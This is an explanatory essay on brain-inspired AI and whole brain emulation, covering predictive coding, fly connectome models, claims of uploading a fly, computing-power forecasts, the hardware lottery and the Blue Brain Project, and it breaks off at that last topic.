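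Predictive coding has produced more interesting results in networks with loops. Salvatori and Forasassi's looping network solved 85.7% of a set of hard Sudokus in one attempt with only 105,000 parameters. When it solved each puzzle 1,024 times with the digits relabelled and kept the answer it was most confident in, the figure rose to 99.3%. A larger version without repeated rounds of correction took longer to settle on puzzles that needed longer chains of deduction. An ordinary network that runs once from input to output can't take extra time over a hard problem. But Salvatori and Forasassi took the repeated rounds from HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model, which were trained with backpropagation. The ability to spend longer on harder puzzles seems to come from the loop, which engineers can use without predictive coding's learning rule.

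The most plausible advantage of the learning rule itself is reduced interference, meaning that learning one thing does less damage to another. Song and colleagues emphasise that the network first settles into a pattern of activity consistent with the right answer, then adjusts its weights to fit that pattern. They argue that this suits the conditions in which animals learn.

A small example shows why it might. Suppose one hidden unit drives two outputs, and the input and all the weights are 1, so both outputs are 1. The second output is correct, but the first should be 0. Backpropagation lowers the weight into the hidden unit and the weight to the first output. With a small learning rate $\alpha$, the first output falls by about $2\alpha$, but the second also falls by $\alpha$, even though it was already correct.

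In a predictive coding network, the hidden unit first settles at 2/3. The weight into it falls, as before, but the weight from it to the second output rises, which makes up for most of the loss. The first output falls by $7\alpha/9$ and the second by only $\alpha/9$. The unwanted change in the second output is therefore one seventh of the correction to the first, compared with half under backpropagation.

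That could matter a lot for a system that has to keep learning from one experience after another. It mattered less for reaching GPT-3, because developers train language models on huge mixtures of text in which each correction competes with many others. The benefit also disappears as the method approaches backpropagation, because the settings that make the two match most closely remove the changes in activity that produce the benefit.

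The claimed energy savings are still mostly unproven. Local learning would suit chips that keep memory and computation together, as brains do, but *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) found few implementations on such chips. One of them reproduced a simple form of eye-blink learning with many fewer neurons than other methods used. Kerjan and colleagues got their result on ordinary graphics chips, and they say it is unclear whether anyone could build their network efficiently in hardware.

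By 2026, predictive coding was biologically realistic, with qualifications, and had shown some promise in small tests. Developers of language models could have accepted a method that needed many times more computation if it had produced much better models, but the best reported result on a large task is near-parity with backpropagation.

More funding might have produced that result sooner. Salvatori and Forasassi describe a small community that went from MNIST to ImageNet in a few years, and a larger one would probably have moved faster. But it would have had to start early, because Whittington and Bogacz published the link between predictive coding and supervised learning in 2017, the same year as the transformer and three years before GPT-3. Many of the advances also depended on backpropagation research, including the scaling scheme that made 128 layers possible and the transformer block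 itself. A well-funded predictive coding group in 2018 would most likely have trained a transformer on the same internet text. That model would count as brain-derived because its learning rule came from a theory of the cortex, but its breadth would have come from the text.

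## How far have brain mapping and brain emulation come?

HTM, Monty and predictive coding all required researchers to guess part of how the brain works before they could start engineering. Supporters of whole brain emulation hoped to avoid most of this guessing. To write a program that runs old console games on a laptop, a programmer has to know exactly what the console's processor does with each instruction, but not how the games work. Whole brain emulation applies the same idea, with neurons and synapses in place of the processor.

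### What the 2008 roadmap assumed

The roadmap's hypothesis that low-level facts and update rules are enough rests on Sandberg and Bostrom's argument that knowing how a piece of cortex is wired and responds to signals is logically separate from knowing why it is organised that way. Suppose that neurons firing in rhythm help the brain combine features into one concept. An accurate copy of the neurons would also fire in rhythm, even if its builders had never thought about concepts.

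Sandberg and Bostrom soon qualified this. They wrote that an emulation project would still need some functional understanding of the brain, because researchers need theories to decide which data to collect and some knowledge of how whole brains behave to test the emulation.

The hypothesis also depends on scale separation, which means that events on a small scale affect the larger scale only in ways that a simpler description can capture. Computers have this property, so a programmer can treat a circuit as ones and zeros and ignore the currents. In a turbulent fluid, predicting the large swirls requires modeling the small ones too. If brains are like turbulence in this respect, emulation may be impossible in practice.

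In the roadmap, the first emulation would probably be of an animal with a fixed set of neurons, such as the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302. Next would come an insect or snail that can learn, then a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and finally a human. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested training the insect or snail before scanning its brain, to see whether the emulation remembered the training. By 2026 nobody had a working emulation of even the worm.

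*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) divided the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running the resulting model. In their 2025 survey, Zanichelli and colleagues instead list recording the brain's activity, mapping its wiring and modelling it. In 2008 it was still an open question whether researchers could deduce what each neuron does from images of dead tissue. They still couldn't by 2025, so the newer list includes recording.

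### Recording activity

Modellers use recordings to set the numbers that the wiring doesn't supply, such as how easily each neuron fires, and to check the finished model.

Researchers can record neurons with electrodes, which pick up the electrical signals of nearby cells, or with a microscope, after genetically altering the neurons to make a protein that glows when they are active. In calcium imaging, the most common version, the protein responds to calcium. Voltage imaging is fast enough to show single spikes but covers fewer cells. With optogenetics, researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light to see what those neurons cause.

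Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that these methods collected about a hundred times as much data in 2025 as in 2008. Electrodes can now record several thousand neurons at once, and calcium imaging has reached about a million in a mouse. In his essay for Asimov Press, Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey, writes that the best optical recordings capture a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Recording all 70 million neurons of a mouse 200 times a second would take 700 times as many, or 14 billion readings a second.

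No method has recorded single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal. Even in the worm, the best recordings cover about half of its neurons. Schons expects recording every neuron to remain infeasible in the near term for any brain larger than a cubic millimetre, which includes every mammal's.

Modellers most want recordings and wiring from the same animal. Teams at Harvard, Google and Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, spent about five years and more than $10 million trying to collect both. After hundreds of attempts, they recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish as it responded to various tasks, and then scanned its brain. Schons wrote in 2026 that people were still correcting the wiring map.

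### Mapping the wiring

Mapping destroys the brain, so any recording has to come first. The standard process has five steps.

1. Fix. Chemicals preserve the tissue's structure after death, and heavy metals make the cells visible to an electron microscope.
2. Slice. A machine cuts the brain into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick. (A human hair is very roughly 80,000 nanometres wide.)
3. Image. Electron microscopes photograph every section in enough detail to show individual synapses.
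4. Trace. Software aligns the images, follows each neuron from one section to the next and marks the synapses.
5. Proofread. People look for places where the software has broken one neuron into pieces or joined separate neurons together, and correct them.

Detailed brain images take up a lot of storage. Schons gives each image point a size of about 10 nanometres in each direction, so a cubic millimetre contains about $10^{15}$ points. At one byte each, that is a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. A mouse brain is several hundred times larger, so imaging all of it this way would produce several hundred petabytes.

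Proofreading has been the slowest step. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, and a mouse neuron, which is much bigger and has more branches, can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, proofreading every neuron in a mouse brain would take 2.8 billion hours, or a year's work for about 1.4 million people. This is why improvements in tracing software have changed the estimates so much.

Electron microscopes also produce only grey images, which show where a synapse is but very little about its molecules, which affect how strong the synapse is and how the neuron responds. Expansion microscopy may help. Researchers infuse the tissue with a polymer that absorbs water and swells, and they can now enlarge a brain to about twenty times its normal width. An ordinary light microscope can't resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometres, but after twentyfold expansion it can resolve details that were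 originally about 10 nanometres across. Researchers can also attach coloured labels to particular proteins. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses combinations of labels to give each neuron its own colour code, which makes it easier to trace.

FlyWire, a consortium led from Princeton, published the first complete map of an adult fly's brain in October 2024, more than four years after GPT-3. The map has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Mineault (2026), a neuroscientist, says in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that proofreading its first version took 33 person-years, or a little under half an hour per neuron.

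### A fly brain in software

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned FlyWire's map into a working model of about 127,400 neurons. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes an earlier model of 20,089 neurons, whose connections were inferred from the neurons' shapes.

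Shiu and colleagues treated every neuron as identical except for its connections. If $v$ is a neuron's voltage and $g$ is the input it is receiving, then

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - V_{rest})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\tau}$$

where the resting voltage $V_{rest}$ is −52 millivolts, $T$ is 20 milliseconds and $\tau$ is 5 milliseconds. When another neuron spikes, $g$ changes by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two. It goes up if the spiking neuron is of a type that excites others and down if it is of a type that inhibits them. If $v$ reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and resets.

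Under these equations, a single spike raises the receiving neuron's voltage by at most about 0.043 millivolts per synapse. A neuron at rest needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so a single spike can trigger it only if at least about 160 synapses connect the two neurons. Otherwise, several spikes have to arrive close together.

The researchers took every number except the 0.275 from the map or from earlier experiments. They didn't train the model on any behaviour.

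Their main tests concerned feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a folding mouthpart. The researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. With the sugar neurons firing 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every simulation, but after the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it responded in only 1 of 100. This shows that the fly's own wiring was responsible for the result. Most of the cortical projects lacked this sort of ablation.

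The researchers then compared the model with living flies, using 106 types of neuron that they could both identify on the map and switch on with light. The model predicted that 11 of these would trigger MN9, and 10 of the 11 did make flies extend the proboscis. Of the 95 types that it predicted would do nothing, 4 had an effect. In total, 101 of the 106 predictions (95%) were right. But most types of neuron have nothing to do with the proboscis, so guessing that none of the 106 would have any effect would have been right 87% of the time.

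The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test. Without the 106, the figure is 84%, which is probably the better guide and is still impressive for such a simple model. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppresses feeding. This was a surprise, because scientists had thought these neurons attracted flies to low levels of salt, but experiments in real flies confirmed it.

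Most of the errors had identifiable causes. The model's neurons are silent unless something activates them, so switching on an inhibitory neuron has no effect when there is no activity for it to suppress. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act at a distance from the synapse, and one of the neurons it got wrong appears to depend on them. It doesn't include direct electrical connections between neurons either.

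The model is a long way from a working brain. Strong sugar stimulation activated 455 neurons, less than 0.4% of the total, and the model can't learn because its connections never change. To count as a brain emulation on the roadmap's scale of success, a model must at least produce a good range of an animal's basic brain activity, such as the activity of being awake or asleep. This model doesn't meet that standard because it has no activity without stimulation.

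### Training the numbers that the map leaves out

Researchers can also fill the gaps by training the network. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network from the wiring of the parts of the fly's visual system that detect motion. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which left only 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type responds. They set these by training the network with backpropagation to estimate how things were moving in clips from an animated film.

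They did this 50 times from different starting points and compared the ten best networks with the results of 26 earlier studies of real flies. Some types of visual neuron respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Together, the ten networks predicted the right preference for all 32 types whose preference was known. The networks also correctly predicted that the types called T4 and T5 detect the direction of motion, without being trained on recordings of any neuron.

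Accurate predictions required both the wiring and the training. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the networks still predicted neurons' preferences for light and dark but were poor at predicting which direction of motion a neuron prefers. Trained networks that had only the average connections between cell types, without the detailed wiring, also made poor predictions.

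Wiring and training together still didn't fully determine how the simulated neurons behaved. One kind of T4 neuron responds to upward motion in real flies, but in some of the 50 networks it responded to downward motion, and in others it had no preferred direction. The networks that got the direction right did best on the motion task, but those that got it backwards were less than half a per cent worse. For a circuit that biologists knew less about, it would be risky to choose between networks by their performance on the task. Lappalainen and colleagues point out that one measurement from a living fly could rule out the wrong networks, and would also help to determine what the neighbouring neurons do.

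This approach might extend to larger brains. In a test with artificial networks, the researchers found that knowing which units connect was much more informative if the connections were sparse, as they are in brains. But the approach would still need a task to train on, and researchers knew what this circuit was for from decades of study. Using a theory of the circuit's function to make up for missing local detail also departs from part of the roadmap's hypothesis. The approach relied on backpropagation and standard deep-learning software, so it was less of an alternative to the methods behind language models than it might seem.

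### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg of the start-up Eon Systems announced on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company had connected Shiu and colleagues' model to a virtual body in a physics simulator, and its video showed the fly walking, rubbing its front legs together and drinking. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that Andregg's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress".

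Andregg (2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. Shiu, who now works at Eon, had already reported 91% for his 164 predictions, so the two figures very likely refer to the same result. If so, the figure measures how often the model correctly predicted the effects of particular neurons in feeding and grooming, not how realistically the virtual fly moves. Futurism reported 95% accuracy, which matches the result of the test on 106 types of neuron.

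The legs were a bigger problem because FlyWire's map covers the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the circuits that control the legs and wings. Eon therefore couldn't have used that fly's wiring to turn brain signals into leg movements. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had published code for the brain model, which was based on Shiu's earlier work, but not for the new part, the connection to the body.

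Maps that include the nerve cord soon followed, including one of about 160,000 neurons that a team led from Harvard and Princeton published in June. Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’* reports that the team found that local circuits in the body parts involved control many behaviours. This makes the missing nerve cord in Eon's fly look more serious.

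On 3 September, Janelia, Google and their partners published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. It contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, and took about four years, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. The 300 million connections in the second title are about six times FlyWire's synapse count, a larger difference than the added nerve cord can plausibly explain. The teams probably counted in different ways, so these totals are a poor measure of progress.

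The male map set off a craze on X for videos of virtual flies playing the video games Beat Saber and Doom or controlling a robot. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most had no brain model turning what the fly sensed into what it did. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said it had learned one song and couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Others had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself by backpropagation. Mineault wrote that in such cases "the connectome is beside the point". A network trained that hard can learn a game whatever its wiring.

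He argues more generally that a connectome gives only the number of synapses between two neurons, so modellers have to guess the synapses' strength and timing, find them in the literature or fit them. He still called the map an important set of constraints, and he was pleased that the public was playing with it.

Mineault also gives a reason not to expect the same success with mammals. Fly brains are very similar from one fly to the next, and much of what they do comes directly from their wiring. Learning determines much more of what the mammalian cortex does. A model built from identical neurons and synapse counts may therefore be a much worse approximation of a mouse brain, and worse still of a human one.

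### What a mouse map would cost

The cost of mapping brains has fallen a long way. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it was about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map, published in 1986, and about $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. Mammal brains are harder to map, and Schons says proofreading alone still costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project might take 17 years. By 2026, Schons thought that five years and $100 million might be enough, though later in the same essay he put the cost of the first mouse map in the "low hundreds of millions".

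| Map | Estimated total | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | about $5 million | about $16,500 |
| Mouse, Wellcome's 2023 estimate | $7 billion to $21 billion | $100 to $300 |
| Mouse, Schons's 2026 estimate | $100 million to a few hundred million | a few dollars |
| First human, Schons's 2026 extrapolation | about $100 billion | about $1 |

Nearly all of the drop between the two mouse estimates comes from proofreading, which Schons assumes will soon be almost fully automatic. He bases this partly on PATHFINDER, a Google machine-learning tool that he says cuts the human work about eightyfold. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading costs by 80 gives roughly $90 million to $260 million, so his estimate is consistent with his assumption. But nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain at anything like that price. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of one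 by 2028.

### When mouse and human emulations might arrive

A map is only part of an emulation. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, he thinks the first convincing mouse emulation could come in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic, and his error bars include ten times the cost and delays of another ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human. The longest delay would put a human emulation close to 2100.

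His human budget is also hard to reconcile with his own extrapolation that the first human map alone would cost about $100 billion. He must be expecting prices to fall further by then.

The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gives similar estimates of three to eight years for the fish and the fly and a few decades for a human. But its article is about the survey that Schons led, which one of the institute's scientists helped to write, so it isn't independent support. Eon, by contrast, planned in March 2026 to emulate a mouse brain within two years, by which time even the government programme expects to have scanned only a small part of one.

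Schons doesn't think AI will shorten the schedule much. A lot of the work involves handling tissue, which can't go faster than the chemistry, and a delay in one of the dozens of steps holds up the rest.

His dates are for emulations of generic brains, and he doesn't expect the first ones to preserve anyone's memories or personality. Researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many individuals, because they can't collect enough from one. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success, a generic emulation would behave and learn like a typical member of its species, while a higher level requires an emulation to recognisably copy a particular brain.

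An emulation of a generic person would be enough for general intelligence if it could learn as people do. But it might start without an education, because an average of many people's synapses might not preserve what any of them had learned. It would then have to learn through changes in its own synapses. Schons lists these changes among the minimum requirements for an emulation, along with wiring, neural activity and the influence of hormones and non-neuronal cells. He says no existing brain model has all of them.

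## Was computing power the obstacle?

A model with all of those ingredients would need a very powerful computer. At the end of their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom guessed that if people pursued emulation successfully, it would be limited by the computing power needed to run a brain in real time and by funding for large scanning facilities.

Computing power might also explain why the less literal approaches, HTM and predictive coding, lagged. They had to run on chips that suited other methods better, and that alone can make an approach fall behind.

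### The forecast from 2008

Engineers measure a computer's speed in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the speed needed at each level of detail by multiplying the number of parts to simulate by the operations per update and the updates per second. They then extrapolated two trends to find when $1 million would buy enough speed. The speed that a dollar bought was rising tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

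Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates in the roadmap ran from $10^{15}$ FLOPS for a model of groups of neurons to $10^{43}$ for a model of every molecule. The two most discussed levels are the spiking network and what they call electrophysiology, which also tracks voltages, currents and ion concentrations in each small compartment of a neuron. For a $1 billion project, they subtracted 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates and 19.1 years from the others.

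| | Spiking network | Electrophysiology |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPS, as printed | $10^{18}$ | $10^{22}$ |
| $1 million, supercomputer trend | 2019 | 2033 |
| $1 million, ordinary-computer trend | 2042 | 2068 |
| $1 billion, supercomputer trend | 2008 | 2022 |
| $1 billion, ordinary-computer trend | 2023 | 2049 |

The $10^{18}$ looks like an error. The same row of the roadmap's table lists $10^{15}$ connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to $10^{19}$. The dates match the printed $10^{18}$, so correcting it would make them about four years later on the supercomputer trend and about six years later on the other trend.

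The supercomputer dates also look too early for the budget. They seem to start from Roadrunner, which passed $10^{15}$ FLOPS in 2008 and which Sandberg and Bostrom themselves priced at about $100 million. At that rate, $1 billion in 2008 would have bought about $10^{16}$ FLOPS, a hundredth of what a spiking network needs even by the printed figure.

### How the dates turned out

El Capitan, an American supercomputer completed in 2024, runs at about $1.74 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPS. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a machine in this class at $600 million. At that price, $1 million buys about $3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPS, roughly 1/350 of what the spiking network needs, so the supercomputer date of 2019 was far too optimistic. The more cautious trend, under which a $1 billion project would reach $10^{18}$ FLOPS in 2023, was fairly accurate.

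That is three years too late to beat GPT-3. A project could have used a slower computer before then, but an emulation that runs slowly also learns slowly. At a hundredth of real-time speed, it would take a century to complete one year of school.

AI companies have since built much bigger clusters of graphics chips (GPUs). Zanichelli and colleagues note that the 100,000 chips of Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, could in theory exceed $10^{20}$ FLOPS at the low numerical precision that AI developers use. That is only a hundredth of the estimate for electrophysiology. If an emulation needs that much detail, computing power is still a serious obstacle.

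### A brain on GPT-4's budget

It also helps to ask how long a brain could have run on the computing that went into a language model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A spiking network at the printed $10^{18}$ FLOPS could have run on that budget for

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{10^{18}} = 2 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 230 \text{ days}$$

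The same budget would run more detailed models for much less time. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a model in which each neuron has five compartments and synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use. Updating every part at every step would take roughly $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPS, so the budget would last about 16 days. It would run the roadmap's electrophysiological model for 33 minutes.

For an emulation of an educated adult, 230 days would be plenty of time to show whether it was generally intelligent. A generic emulation that began without an education might need 20 years of childhood and schooling first. At $10^{18}$ FLOPS, that comes to about $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or 30 times the compute used to train GPT-4. It would also take 20 years to run unless the emulation ran faster than real time.

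The comparison also leaves out the computing needed to fit the model to data before running it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this step to take a lot of computing, but they don't estimate how much because it varies so widely with the model and the data. The virtual body and surroundings would need little computing by comparison. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a convincing world for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOPS, less than a thousandth of what the brain would need.

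### Why arithmetic isn't enough

The comparison with GPT-4 understates the difficulty of emulation because a chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can use them, and a brain simulation does less with each number fetched. When training a language model, a chip applies each block of weights it fetches to many pieces of text, so each weight is used in many operations. In a brain simulation, every synapse has its own strength and often its own changing state, which the chip uses for only a handful of operations before fetching the next synapse's numbers. The chip therefore spends much of its time waiting for memory.

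Memory is also a problem. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed eight bytes for each of $10^{15}$ connections, or 8 petabytes in total. El Capitan is fast enough on paper to run the published spiking network in real time, but the network wouldn't fit in its roughly 5.4 petabytes of fast memory.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected speed to be a harder problem than storage, though they warned that memory capacity was growing faster than the speed of access to it. Since then, the arithmetic speed of chips has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed at which they can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed at which they can send data to one another 1.4-fold. Over ten years, that makes arithmetic about 240 times faster, but memory access only about 10 times faster and links between chips about 5 times faster. Engineers call this gap the memory wall.

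Slow links matter because a spike may have to reach thousands of neurons, many of them on other chips, before the simulation can take its next step. Each step is typically only a tenth of a millisecond.

Programmers can avoid a lot of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Neurons recorded in the human cortex and hippocampus often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second, so a program that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second wastes most of its computation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this event-driven method would cut the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude. But it doesn't cut the memory needed for the synapses, and when a large, densely connected network is very active, keeping track of the spikes can take as much computation as the method saves.

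### Simulations the size of a human brain

The largest attempt so far shows how much these limits slow a simulation. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of 86 billion simplified spiking neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, run on 14,012 GPUs at Fudan University in Shanghai. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second and 118.8 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second. Schons, in an essay for Asimov Press, gives the slower speed as 1/120 of real time and adds that the simulation covered about five minutes of brain time, which would have taken about ten hours at that speed.

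The GPUs were probably doing very little arithmetic for most of that time. At 7 spikes a second, 47.8 trillion synapses carry about $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ signals per second of brain time. Spread over 65 seconds and 14,012 GPUs, that is about 370 million signals per GPU per second. At ten operations per signal, each GPU would do under four billion operations a second on synapses. Updating the neurons might double that, but chips of this kind can do trillions of operations a second.

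Lu and colleagues also had to simplify the network to fit it on the machine. They gave neurons in the cortex an average of 1,000 synapses each, although they note that the real number can be as high as 10,000. They left out signal delays and the synaptic changes that produce learning. With $10^{15}$ synapses, about 20 times as many, the same approach would probably run more than a thousand times slower than real time, if the machine could hold them at all.

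The simulation used brain scans of one of the researchers, but it was not a copy of anyone's brain. The researchers set the number of neurons in each small block of tissue from its volume of grey matter, and estimated the connections between blocks from a type of scan that can't show which way signals travel. They then tuned the synapses until the simulated blood-oxygen signal, which brain scanners measure, resembled the real one. At rest, the two signals had an average correlation of 0.93, but each block contains a very large number of neurons, and many different networks could produce the same average signal.

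Lu and colleagues also used the simulation to predict how pleasant the researcher would find a series of pictures, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ratings. The team inferred his visual cortex activity from scans taken as he looked at the pictures and fed that activity into the model, so the simulation never processed the pictures itself. Across the whole brain, the simulated signal had an average correlation of 0.53 with the real signal in this task.

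Other large simulations made different compromises. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons but only 5.4 trillion synapses, which a Japanese team ran on the K supercomputer 578 times slower than real time. In 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese colleagues simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, K's successor. Their model had 26 billion synapses and about nine million neurons, each with realistic electrical behaviour along its branches, and took about 32 seconds to compute one second of activity. The Fudan model had nearly 10,000 times as many neurons and was only two to four times slower, which gives a rough idea of how much computation the mouse model's extra detail requires.

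### Small brains that fit on one chip

Computing power doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to emulation, because researchers haven't emulated even the animals whose brains are small enough for any laboratory's computer. Sandberg and Bostrom judged in 2008 that modest clusters could already simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies, even with several compartments per neuron. A fly-sized network now fits on a single GPU, but nobody has faithfully emulated a fly, as discussed in the previous section.

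For the worm, it is even clearer that computing power was not the obstacle. Schons writes that one chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times the number of neurons in the worm. He estimates that the simplest model of a mouse brain would need about 20 GPUs and a human one about 20,000. He thinks the central difficulty is getting the data to set each neuron's parameters correctly.

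More computing power can't easily make up for missing data. With enough of it, researchers could try millions of parameter settings and keep those that match the recordings, but many settings may match equally well. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings of neurons alone often can't determine a model's parameters. The networks trained on the fly's visual wiring had the same problem.

Computing power didn't stop anyone from emulating a brain before language models arrived, because nobody got far enough to need a supercomputer. It would have been a problem if the neuroscience had been ready. In 2020, a human brain emulation with simple spiking neurons would have run much slower than real time on any existing computer, and one that needed the detail of the electrophysiological model would have been impossible to run. The roadmap's guess about what would hold the field back was therefore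 wrong, but it was conditional on everything else going well, and in that case it might have been right.

### The hardware lottery

The cortical theories and predictive coding networks needed far less than $10^{18}$ FLOPS, but the available chips may have suited them poorly. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win out over a better one because it suits the available hardware and software.

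Sara Hooker's main example in "The Hardware Lottery" is the neural network. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but computers were slow at the matrix multiplications these needed. GPUs, designed for video games, turned out to do them very fast. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did similar work with a few GPUs.

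A GPU is fast when it can do the same operation on a large block of numbers at once. This suits language models, where nearly every number in the block matters. But in a spiking network most neurons are silent at any moment, and each spike affects synapses scattered across memory, so the GPU must either multiply many zeros or keep jumping around in memory. HTM has a similar problem, since only about 2% of its columns are active at a time. By Hooker's argument, such methods might have done better if the video game industry had happened to need a different chip.

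Spiking networks did gain from GPUs, but not as much as language models did. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on the Fudan simulation, describes GPUs as efficient at solving the equations of simple spiking neurons because they can handle many neurons in parallel. Lu and colleagues found that their program on one GPU ran about ten times faster than NEST, a standard simulator of spiking networks, on one ordinary processor.

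### Chips built for spikes

Engineers have also built chips specifically for spiking networks, which allows a partial test of Hooker's idea. These neuromorphic chips put memory next to many small processors and do most of their work only when a spike arrives. SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester, had a million processor cores by 2018 and could simulate large spiking networks in real time. IBM's TrueNorth chip appeared in 2014, and Intel followed with Loihi and Loihi 2. Hala Point, which Intel built from Loihi 2 chips for Sandia National Laboratories, is among the largest neuromorphic systems.

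| System | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, one chip | 1 million | 256 million | 256 |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | about 110 |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion | about 1,200 to 12,000 |

About 75 Hala Points would have enough neurons for a human brain, but it would take at least 780 to provide enough synapses. Lu and colleagues chose GPUs partly for reasons like this. They thought that neuromorphic systems might one day run a human-scale simulation, but that these systems didn't yet have enough hardware and that the brain's long-range connections would also be difficult to handle.

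Neuromorphic chips have mostly succeeded at saving energy. IBM's researchers ran image-recognition networks on TrueNorth at close to the best accuracy of the day while using a fraction of a watt, but they trained those networks on ordinary hardware with a version of backpropagation. In a 2021 review of results from the Loihi chip, Intel's researchers found that ordinary deep networks gained little from it, while networks with loops and precisely timed spikes could run much faster and use much less energy. None of this work produced a system with broad abilities.

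Supporters of the hardware lottery could answer that the test wasn't fair. TrueNorth arrived only six years before GPT-3, few people could get hold of one, and it was hard to program. Hooker's lottery includes software, and researchers who used GPUs had far better tools. Sandberg and Bostrom had noted one reason for this disadvantage in 2008. They wrote that special chips are costly to develop unless they have other uses, which is why interest in neural-network chips had peaked in the early 1990s. They thought custom hardware might improve value for money 10 to 100 times. On their trends, a hundredfold improvement equals about 7 to 13 years of ordinary hardware progress.

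This is a reasonable defence, and the record of these chips is only moderate evidence against spiking networks. But engineers most lacked a way to train spiking networks so that they kept improving as they grew. The best spiking networks usually got their weights from some form of backpropagation, as IBM's did. A faster chip would have run them more efficiently but would not have provided a better learning method.

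### Which algorithms better chips could have helped

Better hardware would probably have helped HTM somewhat, since its sparse activity suits chips that skip inactive units. But more speed wouldn't have fixed its trouble generalising, so a larger HTM would still have been poorly suited to language.

Monty needed so little arithmetic that computing power didn't limit it. A faster chip wouldn't have helped much until Monty's developers found ways to represent more of the world.

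Predictive coding is the strongest candidate for a method that lost the hardware lottery, because its main disadvantage on a GPU is the computation needed for settling, and a different chip might remove most of that. But at most, such a chip could plausibly have changed which learning rule trained the first language models. It would also have had to be cheap and widely available before 2020, when researchers in the field were still working with small networks.

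## Was money the obstacle?

Developing such a chip would have taken money, as do microscopes, recordings and programmers. If neuroscience-inspired AI and brain emulation lagged mainly because funders ignored them, generous funding should have made a visible difference. The Swiss government and the European Union both spent heavily on attempts to simulate whole brains, which is the closest thing to a test of this.

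### Blue Brain's two decades

Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. The Swiss federal government funded it until it closed at the end of 2024, according to the project. More than 350 people worked there over the years.

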